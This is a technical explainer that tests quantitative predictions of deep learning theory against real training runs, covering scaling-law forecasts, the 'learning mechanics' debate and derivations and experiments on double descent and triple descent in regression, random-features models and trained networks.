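# Quantitative predictions from deep learning theory tested on real training runs

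## What it takes for a theory to predict a training run

Deep learning theory is the attempt to describe mathematically how neural networks learn from data and how well they then perform. Some of its results are numbers or curves that researchers can compare with a real training run, such as the model size at which errors on new data should peak, the step size that should suit a network ten times wider, or the steepness at which training should level off. These predictions vary widely in how well they match real training runs.

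A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Its input, such as the pixels of an image, is a list of numbers. Each *layer* multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The lists between input and output are the network's internal representations. The number of entries in each of these lists is the network's *width*, written $n$, and the number of layers is its *depth*.

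The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to lower the *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave low probability to the word that actually came next. *Gradient descent* computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and takes a step downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

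Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. Training is slow if $\eta$ is too small, and the loss can grow without bound if it is too large. Full-batch gradient descent computes the slope from all the training examples. Most real training is *stochastic* (SGD, for stochastic gradient descent) and uses a small random *batch* of examples at each step. Learning rate, batch size, width and the scale of the initial weights are *hyperparameters*, settings that people choose before training starts. *Training error* is the error on the examples used for fitting, and *test error* is the error on examples the network wasn't trained on.

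*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of a training run: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. An experimenter can write down all four and record every weight and gradient during training. According to the paper, the obstacle to prediction is complexity, because billions of weights interact nonlinearly and nobody has found a simple way to characterize the structure of the data.

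### Why theorists take limits

Physicists met a similar obstacle with gases. A hundred molecules in a box are hard to describe, but $10^{20}$ of them obey a short law relating pressure, volume and temperature. Jamie Simon makes this comparison in *learning mechanics*, an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds part of Simon's research. Simon also gives a simpler example, that $5 + 1/x$ approaches 5 as $x$ grows.

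The most important limit in what follows is infinite width. Each unit in a layer adds up $n$ contributions from the layer below. If those contributions are random and independent, with typical size $\sigma$, their sum has typical size $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so the initial weights have to shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$ to keep the sum from growing with $n$. With that scaling, chance fluctuations average out as $n$ grows, and equations for the whole layer can replace equations for single units. The limit can be taken in more than one way, and how fast the last layer's weights shrink determines whether the internal representations barely change during training (the lazy regime) or change substantially (the rich regime).

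A second limit takes the learning rate $\eta$ to zero while the number of steps grows in proportion to $1/\eta$. The path of gradient descent then becomes a smooth curve satisfying $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$, which theorists call *gradient flow* and can analyze with calculus.

It is an open question whether real networks are close enough to these limits. In the interview, Simon gives a depth of 100 and a width of 10,000 as typical of a large language model. That width is small compared with the trillions of words and word fragments in the training data, whereas a limit that sends width to infinity first assumes that width far exceeds the amount of data. This mismatch matters even though a correction of order $1/n$ would seem negligible at a width of 10,000. Simon and colleagues' *Discretization Hypothesis* is that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one,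 much as a mesh approximates a flowing liquid. They concede that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it if there were no other way to get that benefit.

### Three things called prediction

Researchers use the word "prediction" for three rather different achievements, and one of them needs no theory at all.

A theorist can derive a number before the run. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli did this in 2014 for *deep linear networks*, which keep the layers and drop the nonlinear functions. The task then splits into independent components, or modes, each with a strength $s$ that one can compute from the data. In a two-layer network each mode comes down to a product of two weights, $u = ab$, which has to grow from a small starting value $u_0$ up to $s$. Gradient flow on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$, with $a$ and $b$ starting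 equal, gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u), \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0},$$

where $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which the network has learned half of the mode. Take $u_0 = 0.001$. A mode of strength 4 reaches the halfway point at $t \approx 1.04$ and a mode of strength 1 at $t \approx 3.45$. So the theory fixes both the order of learning and the timetable, with nothing left to adjust, and experiments match the solution. The price is a list of assumptions: inputs with no correlations among them, initial weights already aligned with the task, and a network that nobody would use for anything else.

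An engineer can instead fit a curve to small runs and extend it. The usual curve for loss against computing power $C$ is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

with a floor $L_\infty$, an amplitude $A$ and an exponent $\alpha$ that all come from the fit. A model card from an open language-model project, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, records a striking success of this kind. The project registered its forecast in advance, and the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights, using 300 times less computation than the run itself. The method works outside language too. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, the researchers fitted a law to small runs and then trained five more models, at up to 113 times the largest computing budget in the fit. The worst forecast was off by 0.66%. Yet nothing in either forecast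 depends on knowing why loss should follow a power law, or why the exponent has the value it has.

In the last and weakest sense of prediction, someone notices a regularity in trained networks and a theorist later shows why it had to occur. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues found that at the end of training, a classifier's last internal representations cluster tightly around one point per class, and that these points sit at equal angles from one another, as far apart as geometry allows. For ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees (its cosine is $-1/9$). A year later Zhu and colleagues explained this as the arrangement that minimizes a standard loss with a mild penalty on large weights. The explanation may well be right, but they knew the result they had to reach. It counts as a prediction only if it also implies something that nobody has yet measured.

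### Five questions for any claimed success

A match between theory and experiment can mean a lot or very little. Five questions help to tell which.

1. *Was the prediction stated before the run?* A theorist who has seen the result can choose, quite innocently, the assumptions and the measured quantity that make the comparison come out well. Registration in advance removes that freedom. Training the test models only after the fit removes much of it.

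2. *How many constants did someone fit?* A curve with three free constants can pass through almost any three points that fall and flatten out. Fitted constants also carry their errors forward. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs. If a fit is exact at its largest run but its exponent is off by 0.01, then 300 times further out the loss above the floor is off by a factor of $300^{0.01}$, or about 6%.

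3. *How far is the tested network from the conditions of the derivation?* A training run cannot refute a theorem. It tests the claim that the theorem applies to the network at hand. Success in a very wide network with tiny learning steps may show little more than that the algebra was correct, and failure in an ordinary network may show only that its width was too small.

4. *Would a rival theory or a naive rule give the same answer?* At least three families of theory trace scaling laws to the data: to their geometric dimension, to the way networks pack many features into few units, or to power laws already present in the task. All of them lead to a power law, so the sight of one favours none of them. Naive rules matter as well. Part of any final loss is the floor, which more computation does not lower, and so a small percentage error on the total is a larger one on the part that was hard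 to forecast.

5. *Do the intermediate quantities also behave as the theory requires?* Theories of the lazy regime predict test error on the assumption that internal representations hardly move. Suppose the predicted error is right and the representations moved a great deal. Then the number came out right for some other reason, and there is little cause to trust the next one.

### The case for a "learning mechanics", and the reply

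Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors argued in April 2026 that a theory able to pass such tests is on its way. They call it *learning mechanics*, after the branches of physics, and offer five lines of evidence. Some simplified settings, such as deep linear networks, have exact solutions. Limits such as infinite width simplify the mathematics and still give some insight into real networks. Simple empirical laws govern some large-scale quantities, such as the loss. Theorists can separate hyperparameters from one another, for instance by writing the learning rate as $\eta_0 n^c$ and calculating the exponent $c$, so that a value tuned on a narrow network carries over to a wide one. Very different systems also end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

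Of these lines, only the solvable settings, the limits and the work on hyperparameters provide derived numbers. Empirical laws and similarities between systems show regularities for a theory to explain. They are reasons to expect a theory, but they would hold even if nobody found one.

The fourteen authors, however, want a theory to make "falsifiable quantitative predictions", start from first principles, and state openly where it stops working. They also want accurate predictions of the average case instead of classical learning theory's worst-case guarantees. A 2016 result explains that preference. Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary networks can fit training images whose labels are random. Such a network can only guess on new images, so a guarantee based solely on a network's size and training error cannot rule out performance no better than guessing. In *The paper that killed deep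 learning theory*, the blogger LawrenceC says, with some admitted exaggeration, that this result shattered the field's optimism.

Simon and colleagues concede that solvable linearized networks learn no new features and often lead to overestimates of how much data a network needs. They also concede that the theory behind learning-rate transfer concerns the infinite limit and does not fully explain how well the method works at practical widths, and that no framework could reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance across realistic settings. They call large language models a "heavy lift" that will take considerable time, and for the near term they hope for "local theories" of separate parts of the training process.

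LawrenceC, who reviewed the paper on the Alignment Forum in *Quick Paper Review*, gives these concessions the most weight. LawrenceC argues that the field has so far mainly produced more theory to "retrodict known empirical phenomena". The review grants one exception, the scaling of hyperparameters with width, but discounts it because the same rules can be found by experiment or derived from a toy model. LawrenceC also reports hearing from deep learning engineers that this kind of academic theory has not helped them with language models. Simon told Imbue nearly the opposite, that learning-rate transfer was heavily used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and is now part of how people think about scaling up. Both accounts are hearsay about practices inside companies that publish little about them. The point about toy models is a better objection, though weaker than it seems. A rule that follows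 from a toy model is still a derived rule, so the objection only casts doubt on whether the heavier mathematics was necessary.

One commenter under the review argued that if sophisticated theory shows such "sterility vis-a-vis frontier LLMs", the missing complexity probably lies in the data, and theorists should study that. LawrenceC replied that the random-label experiment had already shown, ten years earlier, that a theory of generalization must refer to what the network is trained to learn. Data also can't be the whole answer, because what is learned depends on the learner too.

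A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC withdrew part of the criticism after further reading turned up a line of work the review had missed. A group at Google Brain worked out how signals travel through random networks before training, and Greg Yang, who collaborated with members of that group, built on their methods to derive the rules for learning-rate transfer. LawrenceC now accepted that at least one tradition had made cumulative progress and "made falsifiable predictions that have been confirmed in practice". A theory that explains why enormous networks generalize at all, why particular architectures work, and which features a network will learn is, in LawrenceC's view, still "far from established".

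## How random-matrix theory derives double descent

Statistics textbooks draw test error as a U-shaped function of model size, because a model with too few parameters misses the pattern in the data and one with too many fits the noise. When the plot continues to larger models, it can show *double descent*. Test error climbs to a peak near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and three co-authors named the curve in 2019 and showed it in small neural networks, random forests and models with random features. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the peak back about three decades further, to Manfred Opper's work on single-layer networks. Theorists therefore knew of the peak long before anyone looked for it in deep networks, but most of the exact curves described below date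 from around 2019 or later, when theorists already knew what shape to expect.

### Least squares at the threshold

The derivation starts from linear regression. Take $n$ training examples ($n$ counts examples here, not width), each with $p$ numerical features $x$ and a label $y = x\cdot\beta + \varepsilon$. The $p$ coefficients in $\beta$ are unknown, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Stack the examples into a table $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. When $p<n$, least squares gives

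$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y, \qquad \hat\beta-\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon .$$

Inverting $X^\top X$ makes the error large when the matrix has small eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue $s$ measures how much the training inputs vary along one direction in feature space, and that direction adds $\sigma^2/s$ to the expected squared error of the coefficients. If the inputs hardly vary along a direction, the labels give almost no information about its coefficient, and a little noise can change the estimate a lot. At $p=n$ there are as many coefficients as labels, so generally only one set of coefficients fits every label, including the noise, and those coefficients may be enormous.

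If the features are independent standard Gaussians, and therefore *isotropic* (the same in every direction), the size of the effect has an exact formula. The error due to noise, the *variance*, is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the diagonal entries of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. Each diagonal entry is one over the squared length of the part of one column of $X$ that is orthogonal to the other $p-1$ columns. That part is a Gaussian vector in $n-p+1$ dimensions, so one over its squared length averages $1/(n-p-1)$. Summing the $p$ entries and multiplying by $\sigma^2$ gives the first line of the formula below, which Breiman and Freedman derived in 1983.

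Past $p=n$, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training labels exactly. The *minimum-norm* solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. As Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, point out, gradient descent started from zero ends up there without any instruction to do so. Every step adds a combination of the training inputs, and only one exact fit is such a combination. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, computed its error. Examples and features trade places in the argument, and the result is

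$$\text{variance} = \begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & p\le n-2,\\[2ex] \sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & p\ge n+2.\end{cases}$$

With 100 examples and $\sigma^2=1$:

| Features $p$ | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50/49 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 90/9 | 10 |
| 98 | 98/1 | 98 |
| 110 | 100/9 | 11 |
| 200 | 100/99 | 1.0 |

At 99, 100 and 101 features, a single data set still gives a finite error, but very large errors are common enough to make the average infinite. The formula also implies that more data can hurt. With $p$ fixed at 100, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 98 raises the variance from 1.0 to 98.

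The error comes down again because, with more columns, the fit can spread the same labels over more coefficients and keep each of them small. But the fit now has *bias*, the error that would remain without noise. Below the threshold there is no bias, provided the features include everything that matters. Above it, the minimum-norm solution lies in the $n$-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs and misses the part of $\beta$ outside that space. On average, that part accounts for a fraction $1-n/p$ of the squared length of $\beta$, or half of it at $p=200$.

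Whether the second descent goes lower than the first depends on which features are added as the model grows. In Hastie and colleagues' isotropic model, where the features always contain the whole signal, the lowest error occurs below the threshold. Belkin and colleagues instead spread the signal over 100 features and gave the regression a random subset. With 40 examples, a signal of squared length 1 and noise variance 0.04, their formula gives an expected error of 1.04 with no features and 0.67 with all 100, and the error never drops below 1.04 before the threshold. Large models do better here because nobody knows in advance which features matter. If someone could add the most useful features first, the best model would again have at most 40 features.

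### The eigenvalues behind the peak

The column-by-column argument works only for Gaussian features. Random-matrix theory instead describes all the eigenvalues at once, an approach that extends to neural networks with a random layer.

As $n$ and $p$ grow with $c=p/n$ fixed, the histogram of the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/n$ settles on a curve, the Marčenko–Pastur law, that doesn't depend on the random draw of $X$. For $c\le 1$ the curve runs from $(1-\sqrt c)^2$ to $(1+\sqrt c)^2$. Its lower edge falls from about 0.086 at $c=0.5$ to 0.0001 at $c=0.98$, and reaches zero at $c=1$.

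To get an error out of this histogram, theorists compute the average of $1/(s+\lambda)$ over the eigenvalues $s$, for a number $\lambda>0$. Call it $m(\lambda)$. Liao, Couillet and Mahoney (2020), in *A Random Matrix Analysis of Random Fourier Features*, use this case as a warm-up. In the limit, $m$ solves

$$c\lambda m^2 + (1+\lambda-c)\,m - 1 = 0 .$$

Below the threshold one can set $\lambda=0$ and read off $m=1/(1-c)$. The variance is $\sigma^2 c\,m=\sigma^2c/(1-c)$, which is the earlier formula for large $n$.

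The number $\lambda$ is also the penalty strength in *ridge regression*, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of squared coefficients to the average squared training error. This discourages large coefficients and limits how much any one direction can contribute. At $p=n$, a penalty of only 0.01 reduces the variance from infinity to about $4.5\sigma^2$. The penalty also adds some bias, so the best $\lambda$ balances the two. Hastie and colleagues proved that for isotropic features the tuned penalty beats the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of $p$ to $n$, and that cross-validation, which picks $\lambda$ by testing on held-out examples, finds the best penalty in the limit. They describe an exception for data in which the signal lies along the directions of greatest variation, where the best penalty can be zero at large $p$.

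By October 2026 the Gaussian result was standard. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) calls it "well-known" and proves it again, but acknowledges that features resembling white noise "often lack practical utility". Linear regression is also a limited model of networks because its parameter count is tied to the number of input features, so enlarging the model means changing the data.

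### A network with a frozen first layer

The *random-features model* removes that tie. It is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and frozen:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i\,\varphi\!\left(\theta_i\cdot x/\sqrt d\right).$$

The input $x$ has $d$ entries, each $\theta_i$ is a random direction, and $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function. Training fits only the output weights $a_i$, so it is ridge regression again, now on $p$ nonlinear features of the input.

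Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, found the exact test error in the limit where $p$, $n$ and $d$ go to infinity with $p/d$ and $n/d$ fixed. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, and the target is a linear function plus, optionally, a random nonlinear one. The predicted error has no fitted parameters and depends on those two ratios, the ridge penalty, the signal-to-noise ratio and two averages that describe $\varphi$. In simulations without label noise, with three examples per input dimension, the measured errors follow the predicted curve closely on both sides of the peak.

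As before, the error depends on the eigenvalues through the inverse of $Z^\top Z$ plus a multiple of the ridge penalty, where $Z$ is the table of feature values. But it also depends on how the eigenvectors line up with the target, which the eigenvalue histogram doesn't include. Mei and Montanari therefore built a larger matrix from the inputs, the random directions and $Z$, so that derivatives of its log-determinant give the error. They then removed one row and column at a time. Because this changes almost nothing in a huge matrix, it yields two coupled equations in place of the single quadratic above.

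The calculation also shows that, for test error, each feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent Gaussian noise. The noise term raises all the small eigenvalues, much as a ridge penalty would, so a nonlinear network is partly regularized even without an added penalty.

The peak is again at $p=n$, but several things differ from linear regression. The peak remains even when the labels contain no noise, because the random first layer is also a source of error. Past the peak, bias and variance both fall, and for a fixed penalty the error is lowest at the largest $p$, where features far outnumber examples. Tuning the penalty at each size removes the peak, and error then falls steadily with $p$. For very wide models, the best penalty is vanishingly small above a critical signal-to-noise ratio, while some penalty helps below it. The nonlinear part of the target acts just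 like label noise, because a model with $p$ proportional to $d$ can learn only the linear part. This seriously limits what the model can represent, since real networks are useful because they learn nonlinear functions.

Inputs on a sphere are also unlike photographs or text. Liao and colleagues generalized the theory so that it needs almost no assumptions about the data, and its predictions match measured errors on real data sets. Their result covers random Fourier features, which take both the cosine and the sine of each random projection, so $N$ projections give $2N$ features. The predicted peak is therefore at $N/n=1/2$ rather than 1.

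Chen and Schaeffer (2021), in *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices*, tracked the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the feature table, which measures how close the fit is to breaking down. In their simulations with 100 examples, the ratio and the test error both peaked at 100 features, as the derivation requires. They also proved that the table is well conditioned once $p$ and $n$ differ by a logarithmic factor.

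### Triple descent

d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, found that test error can peak twice as the number of examples $n$ grows, first when $n$ equals the input dimension $d$ and again when it equals the number of features $p$. The linear part of the features, which spans only $d$ dimensions, causes the first peak, and the noise-like part, which spans all $p$, causes the second.

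Which peak is higher depends on how close $\varphi$ is to linear. On a scale where 1 is linear, tanh (a smooth S-shaped function) scores about 0.92, ReLU (which zeroes negative values) 0.5, and the absolute value 0. More nonlinearity lowers the peak at $n=d$ and raises the one at $n=p$. For any nonlinear $\varphi$, the smallest eigenvalue reaches zero only at $n=p$. At $n=d$ the noise-like part keeps it above zero, so that peak is low and is visible only when the labels are very noisy. In the paper's clearest examples, the noise has five times the variance of the signal.

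The peak at $n=d$ comes entirely from label noise, so it disappears when the labels are clean. Adding a ridge penalty, or averaging the predictions of ten models with different random first layers, flattens the peak at $n=p$ but barely affects the one at $n=d$.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, derived another kind of extra peak, which appears as the number of parameters grows. They studied regression with the neural tangent kernel, which uses a network's gradients to measure similarity between inputs. For a network with one hidden layer, the kernel is the sum of two parts, one for each layer of weights. The first-layer part can fit all $n$ training examples once the network has about $n$ parameters in total. The second-layer part can do so only once the width is about $n$, which means roughly $n^2$ parameters if the input dimension $d$ is comparable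 to $n$. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 input dimensions, the two transitions would come near a thousand parameters and near a million. An experiment that stopped at ten times the first threshold could easily miss the second peak.

### When the peak forms

All these formulas describe the model after training has finished. *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (Bodin and Macris, 2021) solves the random-features model under gradient flow for all training times. The solution assumes, without proof, that certain random quantities settle to their averages, but simulations agree with it.

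The mechanism is visible in a single direction with eigenvalue $s$. Starting from zero, gradient flow has covered a fraction $1-e^{-st}$ of the way to the final coefficient by time $t$, so the direction's contribution to the variance is proportional to

$$\frac{(1-e^{-st})^2}{s}.$$

For $s=0.0001$ this is about 0.01 at $t=10$ and 10,000 at the end, so tiny eigenvalues raise the error very late in training. In Bodin and Macris's plots, the peak at $p=n$ is sharp at $t=10^{10}$, but between $t=1$ and $t=10$ the error there dips and is lower than that of the finished fit. The peak at $n=d$ forms earlier. With sizes fixed at $p=2n$, noisy labels and a small penalty, the error can also fall, rise in a long, low bump and fall again during training.

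### Predictions to check

The position of the peak is the weakest test of this theory, because counting equations and unknowns is enough to predict it. The other predictions listed are harder to match by accident.

1. **Position.** Test error peaks where the number of fitted parameters equals the number of training examples. Adding examples moves the peak to larger models, and at a fixed model size it can make the error worse.
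2. **Label noise.** Noisier labels give a higher peak. In linear regression with all the relevant features, the variance is proportional to $\sigma^2$ and clean labels leave no peak. With random features a peak remains even then.
3. **Regularization.** A ridge penalty tuned separately at each size removes the peak in the random-features model, so that larger models do no worse than smaller ones.
4. **Averaging.** Averaging over models with different random first layers suppresses the peak at $n=p$ but hardly changes one at $n=d$.
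5. **Timing.** The peak at $n=p$ forms late, and early stopping avoids it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and similar practices may explain why scaling studies of language models generally show no double descent. A missing peak is weak support, though, unless someone can bring it back by training the same models for longer.

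## Double descent in trained networks

Training changes every layer of a real network, so the random-features formulas do not apply directly. Only experiments can show how much of the predicted behaviour still occurs.

How much credit the theory deserves depends partly on whether it came before the observations. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved gradient descent in a linear network and found that test error after long training spikes when the network has as many parameters as training examples. They then trained nonlinear networks and found a similar peak, fourteen months before Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. The exact random-features curves came after that paper, but a few months before Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues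 (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the peak in modern image classifiers and translation models. Observation came first for the rise and fall of error *during* training, which Nakkiran and colleagues reported as new in 2019 and Bodin and Macris derived two years later.

### Can one find the peak by counting parameters?

In Advani and Saxe's main experiment, a "teacher" network with random weights labelled 300 random inputs, with noise added, and "student" networks of many sizes learned from them. When the students' first layer was frozen, training too long did the most damage near 300 hidden units, where there was one trained weight per example. When both layers learned, each hidden unit added 16 weights (15 from the inputs and one to the output). One weight per example then corresponds to about 19 hidden units, and the observed peak was close to that.

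In networks with a frozen first layer and as many weights as examples, test error kept growing during training, as the linear theory predicts. The theory did not correctly predict the height of the peak when both layers were trained, because the error there appeared to level off, although at a much higher value than for other network sizes.

Belkin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has ten target outputs, one per digit, so an exact fit has to satisfy 40,000 equations. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Awkwardly, the training procedure changed at the same point. Below it, they started each network from the weights of a smaller trained one, because small networks otherwise tend to get stuck. Above it, they started from random weights. A control run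 with random starts throughout gave noisier results but still showed the peak.

Despite these two results, counting parameters and examples doesn't reliably predict the threshold, because it also depends on the labels. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2018) measured the threshold $N^*$, the smallest number of parameters at which training fits all $P$ examples. With random labels, $N^*$ grew in proportion to $P$. When the labels marked digits as odd or even, $N^*$ was much smaller and grew more slowly than $P$, and it may even level off. Real labels follow patterns, and a network that has learned a pattern needs no extra parameters for further examples of it.

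Their theory gives only an upper limit on $N^*$. Training can get stuck at a positive loss only where no direction leads downhill. The matrix of second derivatives at such a point has two parts. One part adds upward curvature in at most one direction for each example that the network has not yet fitted. The other part curves downward in about half of the $N$ directions. With ReLU units, kinks in the loss block roughly half of those downward directions, so the unfitted examples must take care of at least $N/4$. There can't be more than $P$ unfitted examples, which gives

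$$\frac{N}{4} \le N_\Delta \le P \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N^* \le 4P,$$

where $N_\Delta$ is the number of unfitted examples. The factor of 4 is not purely derived, because the share of directions blocked by kinks (21 to 25%) is a measurement.

The same inequality also predicts that when a network becomes just too small for its data, the number of unfitted examples should jump from zero to at least a quarter of the number of parameters, rather than rising gradually from one or two. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2018) tests this on networks with about 8,000 parameters and three depths, and shows the jump for both random data and MNIST. This is good evidence for the account of how fitting fails, but it does not locate the peak, and the paper calls predicting $N^*(P)$ "a challenge for the future".

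### The peak in modern architectures

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the broadest set of experiments. They used three kinds of network:

- ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, with layer widths of $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ and $k$ no larger than 64, the standard size;
- a five-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, scaled in the same way (about 1.56 million parameters at $k=64$);
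- a six-layer transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, scaled through the length of the lists that represent each word.

The image classifiers learned CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The transformers translated German or English sentences. Once, before training, the experimenters gave between 0 and 20% of the training images a random wrong label. The ResNets trained for 4,000 passes over the data, usually with no penalty on large weights and no early stopping.

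Whenever test error peaked, it did so near the model size at which training error reached zero. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the ResNets' test error only plateaued near that size, but adding wrong labels turned the plateau into a peak. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, a peak appeared even without added noise. The random-features theory also allows for a peak without added noise, which it attributes to the parts of the target that a model cannot represent. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same explanation for deep networks, but as an intuition, not a derivation.

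The effect of label noise on the peak's height agrees qualitatively with theory, but its effect on the peak's position does not. In least squares the peak stays at $p=n$ however noisy the labels are, whereas in these networks more noise moved it towards larger models. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports the same shift, and also finds that deep learning models do not always have a peak at the threshold.

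As predicted, more training data sometimes made models worse. Increasing the translation data from 4,000 to 18,000 sentence pairs lowered the error of most transformers, but it also moved the error peak toward larger models. Some transformers that had been well past the peak were now near it, and their error rose. The effect was milder for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where four times as many images did not improve models within a range of sizes.

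Double descent over training time depended on the size of the model. With 20% wrong labels, a large ResNet's test error fell, rose around the time the network began to fit the training set, and fell again. The test error of a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data had a single minimum, and stopping there was best. The smallest networks improved throughout. The pattern held for three optimizers and three learning-rate schedules, but Nakkiran and colleagues list no case with clean labels. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the error at the end was lower than at the first minimum, so stopping at the first sign of overfitting would have given a worse model. Bodin and Macris derived a similar-looking bump, but for a different model.

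### Effective model complexity

If the number of parameters doesn't fix the peak, something else has to. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed *effective model complexity* (EMC), the largest number of examples that a training procedure $T$ can fit:

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{\mathcal D,\varepsilon}(T) = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the source of the data and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, which they set to 0.1 without a principled reason. The procedure $T$ includes the architecture, the optimizer and the length of training. They hypothesize that raising EMC lowers test error when EMC is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, and may raise or lower it when the two are close.

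In linear regression with $p$ independent features, the EMC for an exact fit is $p$, so it can be calculated in advance. In a deep network, EMC depends on more than the architecture. Random cropping and flipping of the images moved both the threshold and the peak to larger models, although it added no parameters or new photographs. Training the same architecture for longer also raises EMC. No known formula accounts for all these factors, so the only way to find a procedure's EMC is to train with it on data sets of different sizes and find the size at which it stops fitting them.

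The hypothesis therefore links two measurements. This link is informative because the threshold could have moved in these experiments without the peak following it. But the hypothesis doesn't let anyone predict the peak of an untrained model. It is also vague, because Nakkiran and colleagues have no definition of "well below" or "well above" and say they do not fully understand what sets the width of the region in between.

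*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* also argues that larger models past the peak can be more *compressible* than smaller ones that fit the data about equally well, meaning that a shorter description reproduces them. Ranking these models by parameter count would wrongly treat the larger ones as more complex.

### How fast the error falls past the peak

The most serious attempt at a numerical prediction for fully trained networks concerns the second descent. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, started from the fact that two networks with different random starting weights end up as slightly different functions. In a fully connected network of width $h$, the parameter count $N$ grows like $h^2$. The random starting weights make the neural tangent kernel, which governs training at large width,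 vary between runs by about $1/\sqrt h$, or $N^{-1/4}$. The trained outputs vary by the same order. A small random shift in the boundary between two classes does as much good as harm to first order, so the average extra error grows with the *square* of the variation:

$$\epsilon_N - \bar\epsilon_N \approx B_0N^{-1/2} + B_1N^{-3/4}.$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of a single network and $\bar\epsilon_N$ is the error after averaging many. The second term corrects for finite size. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a scaling argument, not a proof.

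They tested it on networks trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with 20 runs at each size. The curve with the predicted exponents fits well, with $B_0=7.6$ and $B_1=-59$. But those constants come from the fit, and they make the correction large. The correction cancels 44% of the leading term at 100,000 parameters and a quarter of it at a million. Fitting a single power law with a free exponent gave 0.42 instead of 0.5. The data are consistent with the derived exponent, but some nearby values would also fit.

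Geiger and colleagues argued that the size of the network's outputs should grow like $1/(N-N^*)$ close to the threshold. The measurements follow that law, although the team adjusted $N^*$ to make the points fall on a straight line. The variance of the outputs also peaks at the threshold and declines beyond it. This is the strongest sign that random-matrix theory identified the right *kind* of cause, because that theory also attributes the peak in test error to variance.

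### Averaging, penalties and early stopping

If variance between random starts causes the extra error, averaging the outputs of several networks should remove most of it. This prediction held up well in two experiments by Geiger and colleagues. In the first, they averaged 20 networks trained on identical data from different starting weights, and test error beyond the threshold became nearly flat. The second used CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network whose threshold was at 24 to 28 filters per layer. Single networks with 40 to 64 filters reached 67 to 72% accuracy, while averages of 20 reached 80.5 to 80.7%, better than the roughly 77.5% of a single network at the largest widths.

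Nakkiran and colleagues also found that a vote among five ResNets helped most near the peak. But each network was trained with its own random set of wrong labels, so the vote averaged out label noise as well as differences in starting weights. This makes the result a weaker test of the theory.

The evidence on penalties is less direct. Nakkiran and colleagues observed double descent in convolutional networks trained with *weight decay*, the usual penalty on large weights, so a penalty doesn't always remove the peak. When they kept a ResNet18 at one size and varied the penalty, test error rose and fell in a similar way. Neither experiment tunes the penalty separately at every size, as the random-features result requires. Nakkiran and three different co-authors studied the tuned case in a 2021 paper, *Optimal regularization can mitigate double descent*. The title states their conclusion, which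 is weaker than a claim that tuning removes the peak.

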